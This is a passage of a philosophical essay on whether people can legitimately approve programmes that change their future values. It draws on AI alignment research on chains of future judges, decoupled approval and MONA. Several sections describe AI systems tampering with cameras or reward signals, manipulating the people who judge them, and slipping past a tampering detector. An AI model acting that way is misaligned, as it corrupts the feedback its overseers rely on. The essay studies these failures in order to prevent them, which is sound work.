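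The criterion can also be too strict. Children do not choose their upbringing and cannot redirect most of it, yet few people think that all upbringing is illegitimate. The purpose of a self-binding directive is to let someone arrange her own treatment and give up the ability to stop it. Her earlier choice might make up for this loss, but a child has made no such choice. Ammann expects parenting and education to be useful tests of the criterion, which she regards as a starting point. She also accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out good changes, such as making everyone peaceful overnight at the press of a button.

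### Refusing a change and imposing one

When Mara refuses the programme, she prevents people from acquiring the values of year thirty, but she doesn't overrule anyone who already has them. No resident of year thirty is pleading with Mara the way the patient with dementia pleads with her doctors. Dresser's objection therefore has little force against a veto before the first stage.

The objection has much more force against a mandate, which requires later people to go through with the plan. Suppose the city approves all three treatments, but by year fifteen most residents no longer want the last one. If the planner administers it anyway because the city approved it in year zero, the planner overrides competent adults on the basis of values they no longer hold. The Russian's document is also a mandate. It takes the decision about the land away from the man he becomes, without doing anything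 to keep him a socialist.

The best case for the initial judge's authority is probably that the residents of year zero, though no wiser than later ones, are the only people who can refuse before the planner has changed anybody. That justifies letting them prevent the planner's changes, but not letting them force a change on people who have come to oppose it.

A lasting veto can become a mandate. Even without the programme, residents in year twenty may come to want an implant that was rejected in year zero. If the old refusal still forbids it, it forces them to live by the values of year zero, much as the landowner might have wished to do with his descendants. A refusal has the most authority over the proposal the judge is considering, and less over people who later ask for something similar without the planner's encouragement.

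### One life and a whole city

If Beck's objection fails, the Russian at least acts for himself. A city has to decide for people who disagree. One person who refuses an implant leaves everybody else free to take it, but if the city votes against the programme, a neighbour of Mara's who has struggled with jealousy for years cannot have the treatment he wants. If the city votes for it, Mara's son grows up in a city that she rejected.

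The city could let each adult decide about treatments that affect only the person who takes them. The treatment for jealousy might qualify, though it also weakens a parent's preference for their own child, which affects the child too. Shared thought is harder to leave to individual choice, because if nine in ten residents have the implant, life in the city also changes for those who don't.

Disagreement among people in year zero also weakens the case for binding later generations to their values. V0 represents many people's values, and a vote of 51 to 49 shows little more than which side was slightly larger that day. A resident born in year five could fairly ask why that majority should count for more than a large majority of the people alive in year thirty.

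Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences change. For groups, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards for how AI systems should behave, rather than have a system maximise everyone's combined preferences. Mara and her neighbour could probably agree that the planner must never put drugs in the water supply, and that people who decline a treatment keep their homes and jobs. Later residents would also have reason to keep such rules, because any of them might end up in a minority.

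But the two of them could accept all these rules and still disagree about whether the programme should begin. They would have to vote on that, and whoever lost would have to live under the decision.

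## Passing the judgement to later selves in short steps

Up-front approval requires someone in year zero to judge year thirty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) outline an alternative in which people judge only the near future and choose whom to trust with the next judgement. Those they choose do the same, until the judgement reaches someone wise enough to assess the far future.

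The outline is an appendix to a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, on a narrower problem. An AI that plans by predicting what cameras will show might choose a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that people look safe whatever has happened to them. The AI must know about the tampering to predict the picture correctly, and the group wants to train it to tell people what it knows.

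Such an AI would answer plain factual questions honestly, such as whether the people on camera are alive. It could not simply say how good a plan is in the long run, because the answer might depend on concepts that nobody has yet. For instance, the plan's value might depend on whether an alien form of life matters morally.

### From one day's judge to the next

Suppose Mara has an AI of this kind. In a simplified version, the procedure works like this:

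1. The AI considers many possible actions. Each leads to a possible world with people in it, including versions of Mara.
2. Mara asks what happens to these people over the next 24 hours, then picks the one whose decisions she would most trust. If one version of her misses a meal because the AI left a door unlocked, and another gets fed, she will probably pick the one who ate. She can also pick somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser.
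3. The person she picks, H₁, picks H₂ in the same way, H₂ picks H₃, and so on. These people don't exist yet, so the AI predicts their choices.
4. After a very long series, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person would like best.

Christiano later illustrated the chain with years instead of days. Someone watching a person in 2030 may be unable to tell whether that person's life is going well, so they rely on a person in 2029 to judge. They can trust the person in 2029 because someone in 2028 has already judged that 2029 is going well, and so on back to the present.

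In the city, Mara would judge only year one. The Mara of year nine, who may have taken the memory drug by then, would judge the implant's arrival. This resembles stepwise approval, except that the AI predicts the whole series of judgements before it acts. If the last judge would hate where an action leads, the AI can avoid that action today.

The real procedure would be more complicated because the future is uncertain. Mara would have to choose between probability distributions over people, and somebody would have to decide how to combine the verdicts of everyone in a distribution. Christiano and colleagues expect this problem to have a solution but don't offer one.

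### Why leave the far future to later people

The main attraction is that present people don't have to understand the far future. The AI barely has to either, because it can keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them, and let them decide later how to use them. It needs to predict little about people in the far future except that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. Christiano also thinks people could take their time while the AI defends them, so their reasoning wouldn't have to improve as fast as the AI does.

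Small errors have many chances to accumulate in a chain this long. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life is the same kind of "bucket brigade". People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they trust that person to choose well in turn. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the process ends well, only that people face much the same question without AI.

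That seems fair for people who live ordinary lives under an AI's protection. The argument also assumes that people are basically reasonable, that keeping them safe is fairly easy, and that they are content for AI systems to wait while they work out what is good. The enhancement programme fits this picture badly, because its planner offers to change what people want instead of waiting for them to work it out.

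Handing a decision to someone with different values can still make sense. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational despite moderate differences in values, if the delegate knows enough more. For example, suppose Mara picks the better of two options 60% of the time. A later self picks the better one by its own values 95% of the time, and its values agree with hers on 80% of such choices. By her values, the later self gets

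0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%

of the choices right, so she should delegate.

But agreement with Mara may fall with successive handovers. If each handover reverses the preferred option in a random 5% of these choices, agreement is about 80% after five handovers and 60% after fifteen. At 60%, the last delegate makes the right choice by Mara's values only 59% of the time, slightly less often than Mara would have herself.

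### Judges who don't live in the world they judge

If future people make the judgement, the AI may gain by changing them, as with the final-reward objective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls it *performative target shift* when an AI's actions influence the values by which people later judge it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that is supposed to gain resources for people. Making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it may be much easier to manipulate people into being delighted with the result.

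Their remedy is to have each world evaluated by people who don't live in it. Suppose the AI can produce world A, where people are fairly well off, or world B, where it has made them easy to please. The residents of A score their world at 70, and those of B score theirs at 95, so an AI that relies on residents' scores chooses B. If it relies instead on somebody outside both worlds, who scores A at 70 and B at 10, it chooses A. Making the residents of B even happier would not raise B's score, because they don't do the scoring.

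The idea comes from research on AI systems that learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) points out that if an agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward there. The paper's remedy, *decoupled* reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in a different state.

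Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a version for approval. At each step the agent takes one action but asks its supervisor about another, drawn independently. Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. An agent that asks about the action it takes will receive 1 for work and 10 for tampering. If it instead asks about an independently drawn action and tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores, giving 6 for work and 5 for tampering. Work scores 1 more on average however often the agent tampers.

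This was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent was supposed to collect apples. Its feedback was recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Real reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training plus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
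| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Training on a score the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approving one step at a time, which gave the agents no reason to create future opportunities to tamper. Separating the question from the action reduced tampering further. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed.

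The theoretical guarantee requires tampering to raise all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own score. For example, a treatment might make people approve of that treatment and nothing else. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate.

Up-front approval already keeps the changes from influencing the judge, since the judge answers before any of them happen. Uesato and colleagues compare their method to a similar one in which an agent describes each action to a human and acts only after the human has scored it. They warn that feedback may be harder to give on actions nobody has taken, because the supervisor has to imagine the results. Someone approving a thirty-year path in year zero has to imagine the results of all thirty years at once.

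The separation protects each judgement in the chain but not the chain as a whole. Mara judges year one from outside, but the person she picks becomes the next judge. If year one changes that person's values in a way Mara doesn't notice, the change affects every later choice.

### Multiplying what is left after each step

Christiano made a related proposal in an earlier online discussion. After each short period, perhaps an hour, people consider the person they have become and say what share of their value has been lost by the replacement. The answer ranges from 0%, if nothing was lost, to 100%, if everything was. Once somebody understands far more than the original AI did, they give a final score, from 0% for a barren universe to 100% for the best possible use of it. The AI's utility is the product

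U = (1 − ℓ₁)(1 − ℓ₂) … (1 − ℓₙ) × s,

where each ℓ is the loss in one step and s is the final score.

Adding up hourly scores would not work. If an AI killed someone and replaced them with a robot accomplice, the excellent scores that followed would soon outweigh the one terrible hour. With multiplication instead, a single loss of 100% makes the total 0 permanently.

Small losses also matter. If the final score is 100% and each of 1,000 steps loses 0.1%, the utility is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With hourly steps, that takes about six weeks. Thirty years contain about 263,000 hours, so keeping 90% of the value would require an average hourly loss below roughly 0.00004%. Nobody could report such a figure reliably. Rounding it down to 0 every hour would give no loss over thirty years, while rounding it up to 0.1% would leave practically nothing. Christiano himself expected many problems with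 this way of combining the numbers.

A more serious weakness is that each loss is measured between one self and the next, never between the first and the last. If each changed self reports no loss, the product stays at 100% however far people move from where they began. The seven Armstrongs might well produce this result, because each had a reason for becoming the next. Yet the first, if asked about the seventh, would probably say that nearly everything had been lost.

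Reporting some loss at each step may not help much if the loss grows with the square of the distance, as in the drift example. If a single move of 10 units loses 100%, ten moves of 1 unit lose 1% each and leave 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a hundred moves of 0.1 units leave about 99%. Shorter steps are used because they are easier to judge, but they also hide more of the total change.

The result also depends on who answers, because a step that changes what people care about also changes how their later selves report the loss.

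### Objections from readers, and Christiano's replies

A participant in that discussion suspected that an AI could make small hidden changes and let them build up until the final judge was corrupt. Christiano replied that tampering serious enough to corrupt the final judgement should score close to 0 when it happens, because the person it produces no longer tracks anything of value. This requires the people judging each step, with whatever help they have, to understand everything about the step that the AI understands. When the participant asked whether a partial understanding would do, Christiano said it would not. His proposal avoids having to define people's values, but it still needs judges who understand each step as well as the AI does, which he considered the core of the safety problem.

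The reply works better against sudden corruption than against the slow corruption the participant had in mind, because a judge could fully understand every small step and still find none that deserves a low score.

*MONA* (2025) suggests another way to close the gap between judge and AI, by limiting what the AI learns to plan. Training rewards the AI for the immediate result of each step, plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The AI gets no extra reward for later benefits that the overseer doesn't foresee, so although it may understand strategies that rely on them, it has little reason from training to use them. The drawback is that the AI also passes up good plans that the overseer can't follow.

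Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible futures to guard against manipulation too subtle to notice. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and nothing in their reasoning looks wrong. But before seeing the advertisement, the viewer would have been indifferent between it and many others. If the AI predicts the effects of 1,000 advertisements, and 999 leave the viewer thinking that a world of paperclips is bad, the AI should not rely on the single exception.

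The same comparison could expose some cases where a planner manipulates people through the order of treatments. If only one of many equally attractive orders leads people to want weaker grief, the planner's choice of that order looks suspicious. The comparison would not help if most orders led people to want this.

Comparing futures can also mislead. Suppose most changes to the atmosphere would slowly drive people mad. The futures with normal air would then be the exceptions, and madness would look like the proper result of reflection. The report's answer is to favour conditions close to those people are adapted to, which would count against an implant that no human has ever had. The method also requires the AI to predict what would have happened if it, or a hostile AI, had acted differently. According to the report, this problem may remain open even if the AI answers factual questions honestly.

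Another reader worried about judges who can't make sense of the future they are shown. Such judges may end up asking whether its residents seem happy, or relying on what the residents write about themselves. Someone could then win approval just by manipulating the residents. Christiano agreed that simply deferring to future people would bring the problem back. But he didn't expect the individual judgements to be very hard, since they resemble deciding what to do tomorrow. He would have people choose in advance which influences they want, instead of trying to recognise manipulative ones. He admitted that even this may be difficult, because people's views develop through social life, where people also compete to influence each other.

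Later judges may have a personal reason not to report mistakes. Someone who has grown wiser might realise that an early step towards their own world was a mistake. If they report it, the AI will choose a different path and they will never exist. Christiano raised this difficulty and doubted that the purest form of his own scheme could overcome it.

### Who can be corrupted, and who must understand what

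With up-front approval, a planner can corrupt only the initial judge, and only before the vote, whereas the chain gives it a new target at every step. If each of thirty yearly judges has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. Daily judges would number about 11,000 over the same period, so even if each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being corrupt, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was.

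Honest mistakes are less dangerous than corruption in the judge, because a later judge who knows more may notice and correct them. A corrupt judge picks the next judge, so the damage is more likely to continue.

The chain requires much less imagination from any one person, because each later judge has lived through the earlier stages. But every judge in the chain must understand their own step about as well as the AI does, whereas the initial judge can refuse a plan for being too hard to understand.

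One critic of schemes like the chain proposed reversing the division of work, so that people settle questions of value early and leave the technical problems to their successors. The critic argued that people share their present values more fully than those of possible later selves, and know more about the pressures they are under now. Someone replied that wiser successors could look for any flaw that people can already foresee. The critic doubted that the successors would think of every flaw, or do so before altering themselves.

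The better procedure for Mara depends on why she would refuse the programme. If she refuses because she cannot imagine year thirty, the chain passes the question to later selves who can. If she would still refuse after understanding year thirty perfectly, up-front approval counts her refusal, while the chain may reach the opposite answer through thirty selves who each trusted the next.

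## Approving stopping rules and revisions together with the path

Suppose the residents of year zero approve the enhancement programme. In year twelve, doctors discover that the implant slowly damages people's memory for faces, which nobody had predicted. In year eighteen, most residents say they would rather keep their grief and jealousy after all, although nobody has learned anything new about the last treatment. If the residents of year zero approved only a list of treatments with dates, they left no guidance for either case.

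They could also have approved conditions for stopping the programme and a procedure for changing it. To write good conditions, they would have had to predict what people partway along the path would want to do. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem for decades, often using Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens as an example.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

Ulysses has to sail past an island where the Sirens sing. He would most like to hear them and then sail home, but anyone who hears them wants to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses his case to introduce three ways of making a series of choices.

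A *myopic* or naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes he will follow it. A myopic Ulysses plans to sail past the Sirens untied and go home, but he stops at their island and never leaves. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want at each later point and considers only the plans he would complete. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and keeps to it even when he would rather do something else. A resolute Ulysses sails past untied and goes home, provided he is able to keep to his plan.

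In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen credits the economist Robert Strotz with distinguishing myopic from sophisticated choice. Much of Strotz's work concerned people who overvalue the near future, like someone who buys a gym membership and then doesn't use it. The Sirens are a different problem, because they change what Ulysses wants. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) recalls that in 1976 he called this kind of case the "potential addict".

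McClennen and two other philosophers, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, have defended resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Gauthier and McClennen think that a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves their concerns best overall, even if it sometimes recommends an act that doesn't serve them best. Suppose a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon, which would cause a day of illness. The money arrives before the afternoon, so the person gains nothing by drinking. Gauthier and McClennen's view implies that a resolute person drinks anyway, which many people find absurd.

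Bratman's more modest version is that people should generally keep to a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. This gives someone who is tempted to spend her monthly retirement savings a reason not to, because she would regret it when she is old. But it works badly for the enhancement programme, because residents may never regret abandoning a stopping rule if they do so after the implant has changed what they care about. The encyclopedia's discussion is mostly about people whose major concerns stay the same, and it allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for somebody who changes too much.

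Up-front approval therefore needs a sophisticated judge. A myopic one would approve a plan because its written version ends well, without asking whether people in year fifteen will follow it. But the procedure shouldn't depend on later residents being resolute, since nobody can count on people to act on values they no longer hold. Like a self-binding directive, it needs an outside constraint, as Ulysses needed the mast. In the city, the planner would have to withhold any treatment that the approved plan rules out, even if residents ask for it. This works only if the planner also stays the same. Miller and Yampolskiy point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an AI system could expect to disagree with its future self.

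### What it is worth to be able to stop

Suppose a programme has two stages. Stage 1 costs 1 and reveals whether stage 2 is worth +10 or −8 by the initial values, with equal probability. If the residents commit themselves to both stages, the programme is worth

−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0.

If they can stop after bad news, they avoid the −8, and the programme is worth

−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

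Suppose stage 1 also changes people, so that they count the bad outcome as +2. They can still stop, but they don't want to, so they go on to stage 2 whatever they learn. By the initial values, the programme is again worth 0. If the residents of year zero write a stopping rule and somebody applies it by the initial values, the programme is worth 4 again.

| How the residents choose | Value they expect in year zero | Value they get, by the initial values |
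|---|---|---|
| Myopically | 4 | 0 |
| With foresight, but no stopping rule | 0 | 0 |
| With a stopping rule applied by the initial values | 4 | 4 |

Residents who foresee the change in their values avoid a disappointment but don't get a better result. Foresight can also lead them to refuse a good programme. If stage 1 cost 2 instead of 1, they would expect the programme to be worth −1 and refuse it, although with a stopping rule it would be worth 3.

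The rule is worth less if the news is unreliable. If the news from stage 1 is right 80% of the time, stage 2 is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 after good news. Good news comes half the time, so the programme is worth 0.5 × 6.4 − 1 = 2.2. Below about 56% accuracy, the residents would do just as well to ignore the news.

Free information can leave people worse off by their present values if it comes with a change in those values. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value will always look at free evidence that may bear on a decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but his result assumes that the person's values stay the same while they learn. Suppose stage 1 is free, and the bad outcome is worth −12. Without stage 1, the residents expect −1 from stage 2, so they refuse it and get 0. With stage 1, the changed residents accept stage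 2 whatever they have learned, for an average of −1 by the values they started with.

### Why voters reject reforms they would later keep

Economists have modelled a similar problem with reforms that change people's jobs instead of their values. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would make a country richer. Their simplest example, scaled to 100 workers, has 40 in an industry that a reform would help and 60 in one that it would hurt. If the reform goes ahead, 20 of the 60 will move to the growing industry. In the end, those 20 and the original 40 gain 0.2 each and the other 40 lose 0.2 each, so a majority would vote to keep the reform.

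Beforehand, though, none of the 60 knows who will be among the 20 who gain. Each has one chance in three of gaining 0.2 and two chances in three of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.067, so all 60 vote against the reform and it fails. These voters are rational and don't mind risk. They know exactly how many people will gain, and that a majority would support the reform once it was in place.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake and approve a reform that most of them will lose from. Suppose 10 workers are in the industry that gains and 90 are in the other. Of those 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Nobody knows in advance who will be in which group, so each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, and everybody votes yes. Once the 70 find that they have lost, they can repeal the reform at the next vote. But if voters reject a reform, they never learn who would have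 gained, so they will go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty about who will gain creates a bias towards leaving things as they are.

In their full model, the uncertainty comes from the cost of changing industries. A small country cuts a tariff, which raises wages in one industry relative to the other. Workers who want to switch must first pay for training, and only then learn how much the move would cost them personally. If people expect the reform to be repealed, they may not think it worth paying for training that they can use only briefly, and so may vote against a reform that they would have accepted as permanent. Stopping rules could have the same effect in the city, because few people would spend years learning to maintain an implant that might soon be withdrawn.

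The residents of year zero might therefore reject the programme because none of them knows who will be lonely in year thirty. This could happen even if they have the same values as everyone else and all expect most people to be happier.

Compensation could solve this. In the first example, if each of the 60 winners pays 0.14, each of the 40 losers receives 0.21 and ends up slightly ahead, so all 100 should vote yes. But the winners are a majority afterwards and can vote to stop paying. The case for binding later people is quite strong here, because the losers agreed to the reform only in return for the payments. A plan that protects people who decline the implant should make that protection as hard to repeal as possible.

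Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s as historical evidence. In each country an authoritarian government opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since other explanations fit them too. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the paper, uses the same model to make one of these explanations precise. Reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and once they have moved they vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known exactly how they would fare.

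For example, suppose a worker earns 10 without the reform. With it, she earns 7 if she stays in her old job, or 12 if she first spends 3 on retraining. The reform leaves her with 9 at best, so she is right to oppose it. Once she has retrained, however, she gets 12 if the reform is kept and 10 if it is repealed, so she votes to keep it. Her later vote shows that she has adapted to the reform, but it doesn't show whether she was wrong to oppose it. This happens even though her values haven't changed. If a city's residents had changed their values too, the city would have even more trouble learning from a later vote.

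### Reforms that create their own supporters

After 1989, the governments of Eastern Europe had to decide whether to introduce market reforms all at once, in a "big bang", or gradually. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled a government that chooses the speed and order of its reforms without knowing for certain how well they will work overall or how they will affect each person. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start.

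The two-stage programme illustrates one reason why. If stage 1 costs 2, residents whose values stay the same would refuse the two stages as a package, which is worth −1 to them, but would accept stage 1 with a right to stop, which is worth 3. Dewatripont and Roland also found that gradual reform may lead to more investment, because investors have less to gain by waiting.

In an earlier model, Dewatripont and Roland considered a government that wants to restructure an industry and lay off many of its workers, but needs the workers to approve, either unanimously or by majority. The workers differ in their other opportunities, which they know better than the government does, so compensating those who leave is expensive. If it is expensive enough that a partial reform is better than a full one, gradual reform is the best policy over time.

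The finding most relevant to up-front approval comes from Dewatripont and Roland's 1995 model, which implies that the best sequence of reforms builds groups of supporters for later ones. Suppose there are 100 voters and two reforms, A and B. Forty people gain from both, and forty lose from both. The remaining twenty gain 3 from A and lose 4 from B, so they would vote against the two together, which would fail by 60 to 40.

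If the government proposes only A, and the twenty don't think ahead, A passes by 60 to 40. Suppose it then turns out that A cannot survive without B, and that undoing A would cancel any gains from it and impose a loss of 2 on each person. The twenty now face a total of −1 with B and −2 without it. They therefore vote for B, and the government gets the whole package that a majority would have refused.

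A planner that arranged stages in this way would manipulate people through the order of its proposals, even if it never changed their values. A government that believes in its reforms may still see the arrangement as good design. As with the implant and the treatment for grief, a single vote on both reforms would protect the twenty.

Both sides of the Eastern European debate wanted reforms that would be hard to undo. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that supporters of a big bang hoped speed would limit what a later government could do, while gradualists hoped to build support at every stage. In a working version of their 1995 paper, Dewatripont and Roland likewise say that strong investment can make gradual reform harder to reverse, and they count this as a possible advantage. Being hard to reverse is a danger for the residents of year zero, who may need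 to stop.

Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, estimated how reform, growth and foreign investment affected each other in transition countries. New reforms lowered growth at first, but countries that had already reformed more grew faster and attracted more investment. Reversals lowered growth. When they used these estimates to simulate the two strategies, even a fairly small chance of reversal favoured gradual reform. *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, a related study, reports that short-sighted politicians strengthen this result and short-sighted voters may weaken it.

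These simulations model economic growth and don't test whether the order of reforms builds support. They also rely on a measure that means the same thing before and after the reforms. An economist in year thirty can compare the city's income with its income in year zero, but can't compare its happiness as easily, because the programme has changed what makes people happy.

### Plans with branches

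The simplest way to combine up-front approval with later learning is a *contingent plan*, which lists what to do in each of several situations. The residents might approve a plan for the drug in year one, the implant in year ten if fewer than one user in 10,000 has lost any memory in trials, and nothing more otherwise. The stopping rule worth 4 is a plan of this kind. It reduces the error of carrying on when the facts turn out badly.

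Adding conditions also gives the judge more to understand. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions could produce 1,024 different futures, and Mara already has trouble judging one. The planner may also propose conditions that it knows the programme will meet. Somebody also has to decide whether the conditions hold. The rule "Stop if the implant does serious harm" leaves that decision to the people of year twelve, who may no longer regard weaker attachments as harm. An auditor can check a limit on memory loss just by counting, but the limit won't catch harms that nobody thought to count.

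Hammond argues that this last problem has no complete solution. He imagines earlier sailors who could either pass close to the island and get home early or take a detour and get home late. They never considered the Sirens, so they chose the shorter route and died. Circe gives Ulysses a better plan by adding possibilities one at a time: sailors who hear the Sirens never leave, the crew could block their ears with wax, and Ulysses could listen if they tied him up. Hammond calls this *enlivening* a decision tree, and thinks that no one can list in advance every branch that will be added.

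He suggests that people can still choose by attaching a number to each point where they can't analyse the plan any further, as an estimate of how well things would go from there. Chess programs do something similar when they can't calculate to the end of a game. After each decision, people discard the branches that can no longer happen, add the ones they have since thought of, and choose again.

This is sensible for chess, where the aim stays the same. In the city, people in year twelve would add branches and estimate their value by V1 or V2, with help from the planner. The residents of year zero can limit this by approving a default rule that the next stage waits until the initial judge has considered any event the plan doesn't mention. It is hard to say how often such events will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to estimate such things from past surprises,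 but thirty years of shared thought may well be more surprising than anything in the city's past.

### Consent at the start and at every stage

The city could require the initial judge to approve the whole path and the people at each stage to agree before it goes ahead. This requirement gives a veto only to people who actually live along the path, whereas the all-selves rule gives one to everyone the planner could produce.

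The second requirement makes it less likely that a plan will be forced on people who have come to oppose it. When the residents of year eighteen refuse the last treatment, they don't get it. Nobody has to decide whether they refused because of new facts or new values, since either is reason enough for a competent adult to decline.

But double consent doesn't improve the two-stage programme if the initial judge answers only once. The judge approves before the news arrives, the changed residents accept stage 2 afterwards, and the programme is worth 0. It is worth 4 only if the initial judge answers again after stage 1, knowing what stage 1 revealed. So the city would need to preserve an initial judge for as long as the programme lasts.

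It would also lose more good programmes. With three stages, the initial judge gives one verdict at the start. The initial judge and the current residents then each give a verdict before each of the other two stages, making five in all. If a good programme has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of reaching the end.

Stopping halfway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. People with the implant might feel each other's jealousy so strongly that they are miserable until the last treatment weakens the jealousy. The residents of year eighteen would have very little freedom to use their right to refuse that treatment, like the Oregon voters whose schools would close if they rejected a budget. A planner that wanted the last treatment could design the implant stage to have this effect. To prevent this, the initial judge has to approve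 every point at which the path might end, and a plan with three stages has three such points.

Double consent gives residents a right to stop, but not to continue past the stopping rule. If the rule forbids stage 2 after bad news and the changed residents want to proceed, the initial judge overrules them. Like any mandate, this is harder to justify than refusing the programme at the start. The best argument for overruling them is probably that they agreed to the rule before stage 1 and now want to break it because of the planner's own treatment. That argument weakens as the share of residents born after the vote grows.

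### Trials that some people can watch from outside

Mistakes about the early stages of a path do less harm if those stages are reversible. Hammond quotes a classic argument for this from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. People who invest too little in a project can invest more once they have learned from experience, but they can't take back an irreversible investment that turns out to be a mistake. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it removes.

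Being able to reverse a treatment is not much use if the treatment stops people wanting to. It helps more if only some people have it. Suppose a tenth of the city tries stage 1 first, at a cost of 0.1, and everybody learns from the trial. After bad news, the programme stops there. After good news, the other residents have stage 1 too, and the city goes on to stage 2. The expected value is

−0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.9 + 10) = 4.45.

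This is better than the 4 from a stopping rule alone, because fewer people are harmed if the treatment turns out badly. More importantly, the nine in ten residents who have not had the treatment still hold something close to the initial values. They can question the volunteers about their enthusiasm and decide whether it reflects a discovery or only a change of taste.

The volunteers will probably be people who already liked the idea, so their experience may not predict how Mara would fare. Shared thought among a tenth of the residents may also be very different from shared thought among all of them. And if the implant would relieve loneliness, a ten-year trial would harm most lonely people by making them wait for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Hammond also quotes, makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should not permit possibly harmful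 actions while scientists still disagree about them. He argues that the principle gives governments no guidance once people consider the risks of every option.

### Voting again after a certain amount of change

The city could also set a limit on how far people's values may move before everyone votes again. Unlike a cap on the number of steps, this limit can't be evaded by making each step larger. It is meant to make it less likely that people drift a long way without noticing.

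How well it works depends on the size of the limit. In the earlier drift example, people accept change in small pieces but refuse it in large ones. If they vote on every unit of change, they approve each one and drift all the way, but if they vote on three units at a time, they refuse the first proposal. Frequent votes therefore protect these people less than rare votes on larger changes, even though frequent votes sound safer.

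This happens because each vote resets the starting point. If the initial judge instead scores every proposal from year zero, voting on every unit stops the change after the first unit, and voting on every three units still prevents any change. Frequent votes add little protection against drift unless the initial values count toward the result.

The limit also requires somebody to measure how far apart two sets of values are, and a small error could trigger a vote too early or too late. That person would also have to distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs, since residents who learn that the implant damages memory will answer many questions differently even though their values are the same.

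### New facts or new values

One way to separate the two is to give the initial judge only the new facts. If the judge, still applying V0, now agrees with what later residents want, the facts explain the change of plan. If the judge still disagrees, later residents probably want the change because their values have changed.

In the two-stage programme, V0 scores stage 2 at +1 on average before stage 1 and at −8 after bad news, a drop of 9 caused by the news. The changed residents score the same stage at +2, and this difference of 10 comes from the change in their values. The city should revise the plan and stop because of the news, and the change in values should not lead it to resume.

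The numbers are hard to get in practice. The cognitive state in Carroll and colleagues' model does not separate beliefs from preferences, so the model represents a change in someone's scores but not the reason for it. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

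Alice may have recovered, and then the assistant should probably order the food, because the reason for her instruction no longer applies. Or the assistant may have learned in training that Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She would sound much the same either way. An assistant that has been soothing her should not decide which explanation is right. For the same reason, a planner that has spent ten years changing a city should not be the one to classify the city's changes of mind.

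Independent critics could present the facts instead, but anyone who chooses which facts the initial judge hears has some influence over the answer. If the judge is a stand-in, it may also be least reliable here, because the new facts concern things nobody had encountered when the city built it.

Some learning fits neither category well. Hammond suggests that if an experience only teaches people something, one can treat it as a change in which possibilities they consider and how likely they think each is. If it also changes who they are, he considers the problem much harder and mostly leaves it to others. The implant would both teach people and change them. A woman who has had it for five years might say she never understood how lonely she was before. She may have learned a fact about her earlier life that she couldn't notice at the time, or that life may look lonely to her only because she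 now can't bear to be alone.

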